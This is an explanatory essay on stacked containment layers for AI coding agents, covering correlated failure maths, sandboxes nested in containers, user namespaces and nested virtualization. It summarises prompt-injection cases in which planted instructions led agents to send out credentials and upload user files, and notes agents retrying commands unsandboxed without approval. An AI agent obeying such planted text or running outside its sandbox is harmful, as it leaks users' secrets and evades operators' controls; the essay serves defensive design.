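# When stacked containment layers interfere instead of adding protection

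## Why layers are stacked and what the arithmetic assumes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as running a command or calling an outside service, and the software around the model carries them out. The model can misread its task or follow an instruction that somebody has planted in a file it opens, so people who run agents limit what the agent can do and reach. Each limit is a containment layer, and operators often use several at once, which engineers call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats defence in depth as a core principle of risk management, but notes that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

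Layers are stacked because every layer has holes, and the next layer should catch most of what comes through them. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates this with slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes line up.

*Secure Agent Harness Execution*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in August 2026, describes seven layers around the agents it uses for security testing: an isolated network, a virtual machine, containers, a process sandbox, a check on tool calls, a check on shell commands, and limits on time, volume and spending. CrowdStrike calls each layer independent and writes that "a failure or misconfiguration in one is caught by the others". The company says none of its agents has escaped so far. But it also says that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment and that the checks on tool calls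 and shell commands do not back each other up, which weakens the claim that other layers will catch a failure. CrowdStrike gives no figures for how often any layer fails, alone or together with another.

### What each layer restricts and what it depends on

Suppose a developer pastes setup instructions from a colleague's email into a coding agent with shell access to their laptop, and one step tells the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested this attack on itself in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into launching the agent with such a prompt, and the agent sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 retries, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The question is which containment layer would have stopped it.

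A process sandbox is a set of operating-system restrictions on one program and the programs it starts. Claude Code's version lets shell commands read files and write inside the project folder, and denies them network access by default. Unless someone had blocked the credentials folder, the command in the example could still read the credentials, but it could not send them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these rules, and Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that a kernel flaw could let a sandboxed program escape. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that the built-in sandbox confines only shell commands. File tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and outside tool servers run on the host unless the user isolates the whole program.

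A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, users and network. The credentials are absent from that view unless someone has mounted the folder that holds them. But the container still shares the host's kernel, which directly handles every request its programs make to the operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly endanger the host. The host's safety depends instead on the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, and on the code that imitates hardware devices.

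A network filter restricts where traffic may go, usually by a list of approved domains. By default, Anthropic's proxy relies on the hostname the sandboxed program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. The filter also depends on the security of every service behind an approved name. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has to reach Anthropic's servers. Someone showed that a planted file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the approved list.

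An action gate allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs, whereas the isolation layers limit what the action can reach while it runs. The gate may be a list of text patterns, a second language model or a person. Any of these can catch a harm only if it shows in the proposed action. A person also has to be paying attention, and Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw. In the credentials example, a gate that looks for departures from the user's wishes would find little, because the user supplied the instruction.

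Finally, a monitor watches activity and raises an alarm or keeps a record. It depends on the activity being observable and on someone or something reacting in time. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on accident protection at the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a reliable and independent barrier is useless if it responds after the damage has become irreversible. For example, credentials can leave in a single request, before any response to the alarm.

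These dependencies cast some doubt on CrowdStrike's wording. Its process sandbox relies on kernel enforcement, and the company concedes that a kernel exploit would defeat it, leaving that threat to the container and virtual-machine layers. The virtual machine is a good answer, but ordinary containers are a poor one because if the sandbox and the container run on the same guest kernel, one flaw in that kernel can defeat both. Such a flaw is a common cause, meaning a single fault, assumption or dependency that defeats several layers.

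### The multiplication argument

The numerical argument for stacking layers uses each layer's miss rate, the share of harmful cases it fails to stop. If two layers miss independently, the share that both miss (the joint miss rate) is the product of their miss rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes how designers apply this argument to action gates. In that paper, a layer that matches fixed patterns in an action's text missed 13.4% of the cases it should have blocked, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. If the two missed independently, their joint miss rate would be about 1.4%.

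Some designers simply assert that failure probabilities multiply. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers for government chatbots and states that the chance of an attack passing all of them is the product of their individual failure probabilities. In the paper's own simulation, four of the layers together detected 72.9% of adversarial scenarios, so more than a quarter got through all four. Four independent layers would produce that result if each missed about 72% of scenarios. Layers that each missed far fewer could also produce it if their misses overlapped, so the combined figure doesn't show whether the layers fail independently.

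Part of the trouble is that "independent" has more than one meaning. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recall that early writers on fault-tolerant software spoke of independent teams building independent versions that would fail independently. Only the last use has a formal definition. If two versions each fail once in a thousand demands and their failures are statistically independent, they will fail together once in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini consider claims of independent failure hard to justify and "rarely (if ever) correct". CrowdStrike's layers are plausibly independent in an engineering sense, because they are separate mechanisms in separate places. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if their failures are also statistically independent, which building them separately does not ensure.

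For two layers the exact correction is short. Score each harmful case 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that stops it. The average score of a layer is its miss rate, and the average of the two scores multiplied together is the joint miss rate. The average of a product always equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two scores move together. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, φ (phi), and a column of zeros and ones with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Hence

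P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to defences around language models and note that the usual multiplication of miss rates is the special case φ = 0. If each of two layers misses 10% of cases, the first term is 1%. The square root is 0.09, so at φ = 0.4 the second term adds 3.6 percentage points and the joint miss rate is 4.6%.

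| φ | Joint miss rate when each layer misses 10% | Joint miss rate when each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

The right-hand column is more worrying. A correlation of only 0.1 roughly doubles the joint miss rate for the weaker layers and multiplies it by eleven for the layers that miss only 1%. As layers improve, the joint miss rate depends more on φ and less on the product of the individual miss rates. This is unfortunate, because people stack layers to get very low rates.

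The identity assumes that two layers judge the same input side by side, as Alotaibi and Ahmed stress, but in a real chain one layer may alter what the next one receives. Also, φ cannot reach 1 when the layers have different miss rates, because they cannot then fail on exactly the same cases. Yang gives the maximum φ as √(p₁(1−p₂)/(p₂(1−p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller miss rate. For the pattern layer and judge above, this is about 0.87. At that value the pair misses 10.5% together, exactly what the judge misses alone. A φ that looks moderate may therefore be close to the worst possible for a given pair.

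Adding layers widens the gap between the failure rates for independent and perfectly correlated failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add no protection. A single technique that failed 1% of the time would fail a tenth as often as that stack.

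Dung and Mai then ask where real techniques fall between those extremes. They take seven methods of alignment, which is the effort to make a model's own behaviour safe, and seven conditions under which a method might fail, and argue cell by cell whether each condition threatens each method. Three of the methods train a model on feedback or on labels from a weaker supervisor: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same with AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation. On their analysis these share five failure conditions:

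- very high or suddenly rising AI capability
- a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour
- "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model misbehave broadly
- tasks whose results are no easier to check than to produce
- good behaviour in training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

Other pairs overlap less. In the comparison table, debate (two models argue before a human judge) and representation engineering (researchers read and adjust a model's internal activity) share only the last condition.

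This is a theoretical exercise, which Dung and Mai describe as exploratory and uncertain. It records whether a condition could defeat a method but doesn't estimate how often, so it gives no value for φ. Its judgements are also not entirely consistent. In iterated amplification, for example, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers. The table lists this method as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text describes both as risks for it. The exercise covers alignment methods and leaves out monitoring and other controls that limit harm from a misaligned model. Its approach can still be applied to containment, by taking one shared condition at a time and asking which layers it could defeat.

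### Three ways a stack can fall short

The identity captures correlated failure, in which each layer works as well as it does alone but the layers miss the same cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot whose input and output filters both cannot parse Telugu written in Latin letters, though neither filter affects the other.

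Interference is a change in a layer's own miss rate because another layer is present. Claude Cowork originally ran inside a full virtual machine, and corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their endpoint monitor, software that watches a computer for signs of attack, could not see inside it. The virtual machine that contained the agent also blocked the monitor, which would have worked on the same agent running directly on the host. Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it admits is not as good as live monitoring. Interference can presumably also lower a layer's miss rate. Claude Code's process sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, and since people give prompts less attention the more they see, they may review the remaining ones more carefully.

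Added exposure means that the new layer brings its own flaws. A proxy or monitor is more code, and it often has access to secrets and often reads material that an attacker wrote. Anthropic found that the long-established components across its products (the hypervisor and two tools that restrict requests to the kernel) had held up, while its custom proxy had failed. That incident shows a weak layer more than a harmful one, since without any filter the files could have left by any route. A better example is a smaller episode in which staff were discussing the phishing test in the company's chat system and someone noticed that some internal agents read that chat. The investigation had therefore exposed new agents to the malicious prompt.

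The three problems can produce the same overall miss rate. Two layers that each miss 10% of cases, with φ at 0.4, let through 4.6%. A pair with uncorrelated misses also lets through 4.6% if the second layer misses 10% alone but 46% beside the first. A third pair reaches the same total if its miss rates multiply to 1% as expected but another 3.6% gets through a hole in the newer layer. The first stack needs a different kind of layer, the second needs a different configuration, and the third needs a patch or one component fewer. Telling them apart requires testing each layer alone and in place, as well as counting what escaped.

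### Redundancy and coverage

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that the layers address the same threat. Two layers are redundant when either would stop a given harm, and they provide coverage when each stops a different one. CrowdStrike's two action gates provide coverage, since one is for tool calls and the other is for shell commands. The agent-safety survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes layers mainly as complements that each address a different failure mode. Coverage is worth having, but a layer that cannot act on a threat has a miss rate of 100% for it, so adding that layer does not lower the combined miss rate for that threat.

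Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer's document assistant and hypothetical detection rates. When a user types an instruction meant to override the assistant's rules, 40% of attempts succeed against the model alone, and adding input and output filters cuts that to 6%. When an employee asks for a document they aren't allowed to see, those three layers stop none of the requests. Only an access check on the document helps, cutting the share that succeeds to 2%. Averaging over both threats would make the stack look moderately redundant, even though only one layer protects against the second.

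The phishing test has the same structure. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on the user's intent, so they had nothing to detect when the instruction came from the user. Only limits on file and network access would have worked. Designs do not always show such gaps. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a framework for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, assigns at least two layers to every threat and calls its enforcement points independent, but reports no attack-success rates. Listing two layers for a threat shows that redundancy was intended. The actual redundancy depends on how often each layer stops that threat and how it handles the cases the other misses.

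### What a correlated layer is still worth

A second layer can still reduce harm when its failures are correlated with the first's. Alotaibi and Ahmed write the gain from adding it as p₁ × (1 − the second layer's miss rate on cases the first has missed), which is positive whenever the second layer stops anything the first lets through. In the running example, at φ = 0.4, the second layer misses 46% of what the first lets through, compared with 10% if the layers were independent, but it still removes 54% of the remaining harm. Earlier experiments with separately written programs, the best known by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, also found strongly correlated failures. Littlewood and Strigini report that the combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

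Stacked layers can do better than they would if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe a "tailored" form of diversity in which designers make each layer strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. If they take this far enough, φ becomes negative and the joint miss rate falls below the product of the individual miss rates. This suggests choosing a second layer for how well it catches what the first one misses, even if another candidate has a better overall record.

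The assurance that a second layer can't reduce protection depends on the first layer keeping its miss rate when the second is added. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of cases alone, but 60% once a second is installed. If the second layer misses 30% and the misses are uncorrelated, the stack lets through 18% of cases, compared with 10% for the first layer alone. Correlated failures can at worst make the second layer useless, while interference and added exposure can make the stack less safe than a single layer.

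## An agent's sandbox started inside a container

Developers can run Claude Code inside a container and also turn on Claude Code's process sandbox, which is off by default. Anthropic suggests combining them so that the sandbox limits individual commands within the container's outer boundary. But in an ordinary container, the sandbox often can't start in its normal form, and the usual fixes weaken either the sandbox or the container.

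### What bubblewrap has to create

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that starts a program inside a set of namespaces. A namespace is a Linux feature that gives a process a separate view of one resource, such as files, processes or the network. McVittie (2024), a bubblewrap maintainer, describes it in *Linux* as a toolkit for making sandboxes, so the strength of each sandbox depends on what the calling program requests.

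Creating most namespaces requires administrator powers. Bubblewrap gets these by first creating a user namespace, in which an ordinary user can hold administrator powers that apply only inside it. It then uses those powers to create the other namespaces. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also uses bubblewrap, and *codex-linux-sandbox* describes a sandbox with its own user and process namespaces. The file system is read-only except for the project folder, and sensitive subfolders such as .git remain read-only within that folder. If the policy restricts network access, the sandbox also gets its own network namespace. Claude Code likewise runs each command in a network namespace with no outside connection, and a second tool, socat, relays traffic to the proxy that checks domain names.

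The sandbox also needs /proc, a virtual folder where the kernel exposes information about itself and running processes. A fresh /proc mounted inside a new process namespace lists only the processes in that namespace. Without this fresh mount, a sandboxed command could still read about processes outside the sandbox.

Bubblewrap fails with the error "Operation not permitted" when it tries to mount a fresh /proc inside an unprivileged container, which lacks administrator powers over the host, according to Anthropic's troubleshooting advice. One of the container's own protections causes the failure. Docker and similar software cover the parts of a container's /proc through which a process could read or change the shared kernel's settings. A fresh /proc would lack those covers, so Linux lets a process in a user namespace mount one only if the existing /proc is fully visible.

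Some containers stop bubblewrap even earlier. Docker filters the requests that a container's programs make to the kernel, and according to Docker, the default filter (a seccomp profile) denies requests to create new namespaces.

### What the weaker setting gives up

Claude Code has a setting, enableWeakerNestedSandbox, for containers that block a fresh /proc mount. It makes the sandbox reuse the container's existing /proc, so sandboxed commands can read process information that a fresh /proc would hide. On Linux this normally includes the names and command lines of other processes in the container, and command lines sometimes contain passwords or access tokens. Anthropic advises using the setting only when the container already provides the isolation the user needs.

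Anthropic also warns that the setting "considerably weakens security". That warning is stronger than the specific loss Anthropic describes, since the setting doesn't lift the sandbox's limits on writing files or reaching the network. One possible reason is that some entries in /proc give access to other processes or to kernel settings. The sandbox now depends on the kernel's permission checks to guard entries that a fresh /proc would have left out.

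The setting also doesn't seem to solve the earlier problem. If a container's filter denies new namespaces, changing how the sandbox handles /proc presumably won't help.

Codex also mounts a fresh /proc by default, but its fallback is automatic. OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): add bwrap support (#9938)*, a code change from February 2026, makes Codex retry without the fresh mount if the host or container does not permit it. Since Codex's sandbox includes the whole file system as read-only, the retry probably leaves the container's /proc readable, much as Anthropic's setting does. The automatic fallback is more convenient, but with Anthropic's setting somebody has to choose the weaker sandbox and therefore knows about it.

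### When the sandbox does not start

If a layer cannot run, the software around it can fail open (continue without the layer) or fail closed (stop). Claude Code fails open by default, running the agent's commands without sandboxing if the sandbox cannot start because a dependency is missing or the platform is unsupported. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it exit at startup instead.

The default suits a company that shares one configuration across its machines, because the sandbox does not run on native Windows and the strict setting would make Claude Code exit there. But the sandbox is optional, so anyone who has turned it on presumably wants it. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code shows a warning before it runs commands unsandboxed. That warning may be enough for a developer at a terminal, but in an unattended run there may be nobody to read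 it.

Anthropic describes the failIfUnavailable setting as a response to missing dependencies and unsupported platforms. In a container that blocks /proc, bubblewrap may be installed and the platform supported, so the startup check could pass even though each sandboxed command would then fail. After such a failure, Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox, and in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the retry runs without anyone approving it. An operator who wants the sandbox to fail closed inside a container therefore also needs to set allowUnsandboxedCommands to false. Anthropic's recommended configuration for organisations includes both settings.

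To check that the sandbox works, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a few test commands, including one that tries to create a file in the home directory. Claude has to run them because commands that users type themselves at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

A user called Simon reported in *Sandbox mode unavailable in Dev Container unless disabling security options* that Cursor, a code editor with a coding agent, no longer offered to run commands in a sandbox when used inside a container. The menu still let users approve every command, use a list of approved commands, or run everything. A reply on the forum explained that Cursor tries to create the namespaces at startup and hides the sandbox option if that fails. Hiding the option is better than showing a sandbox that looks active but isn't, although a user in a hurry may well choose to run everything.

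Simon got the option back by switching off the container's entire system-call filter. The reply called this broader than necessary but "generally acceptable" for a development container, and suggested a custom filter for teams with stricter requirements. Simon then asked for a minimal filter that would allow only what the sandbox needs. This seems the right request, since switching off the whole filter also unblocks many system calls that have nothing to do with the sandbox.

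### Why outer layers block user namespaces

Blocking user namespaces is a reasonable precaution. A process that creates one becomes administrator inside it and can use kernel functions that ordinary users normally can't, such as mounting file systems and configuring networks. These powers apply only inside the namespace, but the code that carries out the functions is part of the kernel shared with the host. An attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in that code to take control of the host.

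Bubblewrap and web browsers both need user namespaces to build their sandboxes. Debian, a Linux distribution, has a setting that decides whether ordinary users may create these namespaces, and leaves it on. Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* describes the setting as "a trade-off between different security risks". Turning it off makes some attacks on the kernel harder, but stops bubblewrap from working and browsers from creating their sandboxes.

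Nesting makes the trade-off worse. A post in Fedora Discussion's *Are nested namespaces a security concern?* points out that when namespace-based sandboxes are nested, only the innermost can block the creation of further namespaces. Every outer one has to allow it so that the next can start. A coding agent's container must therefore permit user namespaces before bubblewrap runs. The inner sandbox can then forbid them for shell commands, but other programs in the container, including hooks and local tool servers in the case of Claude Code's built-in sandbox, can still create them.

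#### Ubuntu's exception for one program

Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, restricts user namespaces through AppArmor, a security system that sets permissions for individual programs. From version 24.04, Ubuntu's default policy stops bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces it needs, so Claude Code's sandbox can fail even outside a container. Adding an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap fixes this and keeps the restriction for other programs. The profile Anthropic provides applies to bubblewrap but not to the commands it runs.

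OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives similar advice for Codex. It recommends loading Ubuntu's profile for bubblewrap, which users of 24.04 have to install and users of 25.04 already have. If that does not work, OpenAI says that users can switch off the restriction for the whole machine. This gives up much more protection, because every program on the computer can then create user namespaces.

The exception can also break, because Ubuntu's profile applies only to the copy of bubblewrap in one location. When Codex began using its own bundled copy, the exception no longer applied and the sandbox could fail. OpenAI then changed Codex to prefer the system's copy.

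Containers make exceptions riskier as well as harder to set up. A commenter on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, explains that container managers can lift the restriction for the containers they run, and that one of them, LXD, was doing so. But containers share the host's kernel, so a program inside such a container could then combine user namespaces with a kernel flaw to compromise the whole machine.

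#### Flatpak and Firefox

Flatpak distributes desktop applications for Linux and runs each one in a sandbox built with bubblewrap. It deliberately prevents those applications from creating further user namespaces. Glover (2024), in *Linux*, writes that nested namespaces could bypass Flatpak's security design, and quotes bubblewrap's manual on the danger that a sandboxed process could rearrange its view of the file system. At the time, development versions of Flatpak blocked nested user namespaces with both a system-call filter and a bubblewrap option that caps the number of user namespaces. McVittie calls the pair "possibly redundant", but thinks it is better to be safe.

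Firefox has its own sandbox for the processes that handle web pages. It consists of user namespaces and a system-call filter, according to a comment in Mozilla's bug tracker. When Firefox runs as a Flatpak application, the sandbox can't use user namespaces. emersonbernier writes in the still-open bug report *Figure out how to chroot/use namespace isolation in flatpak* that this disables most of the internal sandbox.

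It is unclear how much protection Firefox loses. A post in Fedora Discussion's *Secure Firefox using native sandbox, Flatpak (Flathub/Fedora)* argues that the loss is smaller than it sounds, because Firefox apparently uses namespaces only as an extra defence. The comment in Mozilla's tracker does not rank the two versions, but notes that Flatpak also confines Firefox's parent process, while the browser's own sandbox does not. A later request to Mozilla for clearer documentation says the related bug reports contain a lot of guesswork about what happens without user namespaces.

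The two sandboxes also protect different things. Flatpak's sandbox limits what a compromised browser can do to the rest of the computer, while Firefox's limits what a malicious web page can do to the browser, including the user's passwords and open sessions. Even a strong Flatpak sandbox cannot protect those passwords and sessions from the page, because they are all inside it.

Flatpak lets an application add an inner boundary without nesting. The application can request a new sandbox alongside the original one, with tighter restrictions if needed. Flatpak creates the namespace itself, so the application never gains the power to do so. Browsers based on Chromium use this feature through an add-on called zypak. According to the Fedora post, Firefox doesn't use it because it would take too much memory without changes to the browser's architecture. McVittie adds that sharing data between separate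 sandboxes has to be done explicitly, with more effort and overhead, and concludes that there is "no single correct answer".

Agents could use the same design. The software that manages the container could start a separate sandbox for each command, so the agent's own container would not need permission to create namespaces. The drawback is that attackers could then target the managing software.

### How Edera counted Sysbox's attack surface

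Software teams sometimes need to run Docker inside a container, for example to build and test other containers. The simple way is to make the outer container privileged, which gives it administrator powers over the host's kernel. Sysbox, a program for running containers, avoids this by giving every container its own user namespace, so software inside can act as administrator while the host treats it as an ordinary user.

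Docker's *Enhanced Container Isolation* uses Sysbox for this reason. Docker says that with Sysbox, even containers started in privileged mode can reach only resources within their own boundary. Sysbox also intercepts some sensitive requests to the kernel and gives each container its own version of parts of /proc.

Edera, which sells a competing product, argues that Sysbox exposes too much of the kernel. For *Sysbox Increases Kernel Attack Surface By 267 Percent*, its researchers tried 40 kernel operations from different kinds of container, all on one machine with one kernel. They counted an operation as reached unless the kernel rejected it with one of two permission errors. Calls that failed for other reasons still counted, because the kernel had already run some of the relevant code, where an attacker could look for flaws.

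| Environment | Operations reached, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Docker container with the default filter | 9 |
| Kubernetes container with no security settings | 13 |
| Sysbox container | 33 |

The headline figure of 267% is correctly calculated as the increase from 9 to 33, divided by 9. Both measurements came from the same machine, which makes the comparison fair in one respect, since differences in kernel version cannot explain the result. Edera has also published the test program and raw results.

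But the percentage depends heavily on which operations Edera chose. The researchers reused a tool they had written to study what an attacker gains from user namespaces, and many of its tests involve creating namespaces or mounting file systems. A system that gives every container a user namespace will score high on these tests. The count also gives every operation equal weight, although some parts of the kernel have had many more flaws than others. It measures how many of the tested operations a container can reach, but not how much more likely an escape is.

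Whether Sysbox improves security also depends largely on what a team would otherwise use. Edera compares Sysbox with an ordinary Docker container, but many teams adopt it to replace a privileged one. Edera found that Sysbox blocks seven operations that a privileged container can reach, which implies that the privileged container reached all 40. Compared with a privileged container, then, Sysbox reduces the number of reachable operations by 17.5%.

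Edera's concern still has some support beyond the count. Nearly half of the kernel vulnerabilities in its earlier survey of those that user namespaces make reachable were in nftables, the kernel's packet-filtering system, which Sysbox containers can reach. Edera also quotes Sysbox's documentation, which lists a 2022 kernel vulnerability that "can negate the extra isolation" because Sysbox containers always use user namespaces.

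Edera's product gives each workload its own kernel, and a container inside it can reach all 40 operations, which by count alone would look even worse than Sysbox. Edera replies that counts are comparable only between containers that share a kernel, since a flaw in a separate kernel doesn't directly expose other workloads. This is a good argument, but it also applies to Docker Desktop, which runs its Sysbox containers inside a virtual machine. A flaw in that machine's kernel would endanger the virtual machine and its other containers before the developer's computer.

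### The administrator-privileged helper

On systems that block user namespaces for ordinary users, an older way to run bubblewrap is for an administrator to mark it as setuid root, so that it runs with full administrator powers whoever starts it. Bubblewrap can then create the sandbox while the restriction on ordinary users stays in place. Debian up to version 10 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux up to version 7 needed this setup.

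The drawback is that bubblewrap becomes a target, because any mistake in a program with full administrator powers may let an ordinary user take over those powers. In April 2026, *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* (McVittie, 2026) announced such a flaw in versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1. Gentoo's *Bubblewrap* (2026), a security notice from another Linux distribution, rates the flaw as high severity and lists its impact as escalation to full administrator privileges. Installing a tool meant to contain programs could therefore add exposure by giving a local attacker control of the machine.

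The flaw affected bubblewrap only in setuid mode, and most distributions no longer install it that way. McVittie notes that two earlier vulnerabilities, from 2016 and 2020, also mattered only in this mode. Version 0.11.2 fixes the new flaw and by default will not run as setuid. McVittie announced that version 0.12.0 would remove setuid mode.

This commits bubblewrap to user namespaces, but it doesn't remove the underlying risk. The risk was concentrated in one small program, the setuid helper, and now lies in the large amount of kernel code that user namespaces rely on. Bubblewrap's maintainers could close off the helper, but systems that block user namespaces now have no supported way to run bubblewrap.

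### When a weaker inner sandbox is worth having

Users running OpenAI's Codex inside a development container can keep its sandbox if the container grants the permissions bubblewrap needs. If the container is the intended boundary, they can instead run Codex with full access so that it does not try to create a second layer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that with full access, a malicious project can steal anything available inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this option only for trusted projects.

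That warning is the best argument for an imperfect inner sandbox. The container protects the host but does little to protect the credentials and files in the container with the agent. Claude Code's sandbox still limits where commands can write and which domains they can reach, even when the container's /proc is visible. A weaker inner sandbox is therefore probably much better than none against theft from within the container. Turning it on also adds little new exposure if the container already permits bubblewrap's namespaces.

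The argument is weaker when an operator has to loosen the container first. Doing so may protect the credentials inside but make an escape to the host more likely. Edera's counts give a rough sense of the scale. Suppose the chance of an escape were proportional to the number of operations a container can reach, and allowing an inner sandbox raised that number from 9 to 33, as Sysbox does. The inner sandbox would then have to stop about 73% of the escapes that got past the loosened container just to restore the original protection.

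The real figure could be much higher or lower, since operations differ in risk and a custom filter could open far fewer of them. The inner sandbox also probably wouldn't stop so many escapes, because it relies on the same kernel as the container. It doesn't protect against an attack that starts in a hook or tool server.

The choice should therefore depend on what each boundary protects. On a server shared with other people's workloads, removing the container's filter to run an inner sandbox seems unwise. If the container holds valuable credentials and already permits user namespaces, keeping the inner sandbox makes sense, even with the weaker /proc. If the container holds only a trusted project and no secrets, the inner sandbox adds less, and OpenAI's full-access option is easier to defend.

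A virtual machine avoids much of this conflict because it has its own kernel. An operator can allow user namespaces inside the virtual machine and run bubblewrap there with a fresh /proc, without exposing more of the host's kernel to the agent's commands. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation of the options it lists.

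## A virtual machine inside a virtual machine

An operator who owns a physical server can start a virtual machine for each agent directly on it. But many operators rent servers from cloud companies, and a rented server is usually a virtual machine already. To give an agent its own kernel there, the operator has to start a second virtual machine inside the first, which engineers call nested virtualization.

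The standard names for the levels are L0, L1 and L2. L0 is the hypervisor that runs on the hardware. L1 is a virtual machine that runs its own hypervisor. That hypervisor starts L2, the innermost virtual machine, where the agent runs. On a rented server, the cloud company controls L0 and its customer controls L1.

An agent in L2 normally has to escape twice to reach the cloud company's host. But nesting requires L0 to do extra work for L1, and the code for this has had serious flaws.

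### How L0 runs two levels on hardware built for one

In *The Turtles Project*, Ben-Yehuda, Day and colleagues (2010) describe how they added nesting on Intel processors to KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor. Intel and AMD processors have special hardware for virtual machines, but it supports only one hypervisor at a time. That hypervisor gives the processor a specification of each machine's starting state, its memory and the events that should interrupt it. Each of those events causes an exit, in which the machine stops and control passes to the hypervisor.

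L1's hypervisor uses the same processor instructions to start machines, but they don't work from inside a virtual machine. Each one causes an exit to L0. L0 therefore has to emulate the virtualization hardware, which means carrying out the instruction in software and giving L1 the result that a real processor would have given. Starting L2 takes four steps:

1. L1 writes a specification for L2 and issues the instruction to start it.
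2. The instruction causes an exit to L0.
3. L0 merges L1's specification with its own requirements into a new one.
4. L0 starts L2 from the merged specification. The processor never loads L1's version.

L0 can't use L1's specification directly because the memory addresses in it are valid only inside L1, so L0 has to convert them into real ones. It also has to merge L1's list of events with its own. If L1's list includes an event that L0 would normally ignore, L0 must add it to the merged list so that it can pass the event on to L1. L0 handles events that concern only itself, such as signals from hardware devices, without involving L1.

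Memory needs similar treatment because an address used by a program in L2 has to go through three translations before it points to real memory, and the hardware can do only two. L0 combines two of the translation tables into one and must update the combined table whenever L1 changes its own. Combining the tables made some workloads more than three times faster than leaving L1 to do the translation in software, but it also means that L0 constantly processes data that L1 controls.

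### Why one event causes many switches

Every exit goes to L0 first, even when L1 has to handle it. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues traced what happens when a program in L2 runs cpuid, an instruction that reports which features the processor has. The instruction causes an exit to L0, which switches to L1. L1 then reads seven fields of its specification for L2 and writes four, and each of these 11 accesses causes another exit to L0. L1's instruction to resume L2 causes one more, for a total of 13 exits, each followed by a switch back into a virtual machine.

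The instruction takes about 100 processor cycles on bare hardware, 2,600 in an ordinary virtual machine and 58,000 in a nested one. The 13 round trips take only about 13,000 of the 58,000. L0 uses much of the rest to prepare the switches and carry out L1's instructions. L1's own code also runs more slowly, because the switching pushes its data out of the processor's caches.

The worst case is a program that does nothing but cause exits. Compiling the Linux kernel took 14.5% longer in a nested machine than in an ordinary virtual machine, and a Java server benchmark lost 7.8% of its score. The paper's headline overhead of 6–8% fits the Java result but not the compilation. Compared with bare hardware, compilation took 25.3% longer and the Java score fell by 14.8%. Coding agents compile a lot of software, so the compilation figures may be the better guide for them.

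These measurements come from a single-core machine in 2010. Intel has since added hardware specifically for nesting, called Shadow VMCS. But switches between levels remain the main source of overhead, according to *Accelerating Nested Virtualization with HyperTurtle*, by Ben Zur, Krebs and colleagues.

### What nesting exposes in L0

Enabling nesting lets a virtual machine reach the code that emulates virtualization hardware, which it otherwise cannot reach. Whoever controls L1 can then write almost anything into L2's specification and memory tables, and L0 has to process it safely.

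L0 failed to do so in CVE-2021-29657, a flaw in KVM's code for nesting on AMD processors. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-29657* (2021), an attacker who controlled L1 on an AMD host with nesting enabled could gain unrestricted access to registers that control the host's processor, and possibly escape to the host. NIST's *CVE-2021-29657 Detail* (2021) lists Linux versions before 5.11.12 as affected. Red Hat rated the flaw only moderate, presumably in part because its Linux distribution left nesting off by default and did not support it for production use.

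Two similar flaws followed that August. Cascella (2021), in *SVM nested virtualization issues in KVM*, attributes both to missing checks on fields that L1 supplies for L2. One could have let L2 read and write the host's physical memory, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-3653*. The attack required a malicious L1, but it would have given L2 access to memory that both layers of virtualization should have protected.

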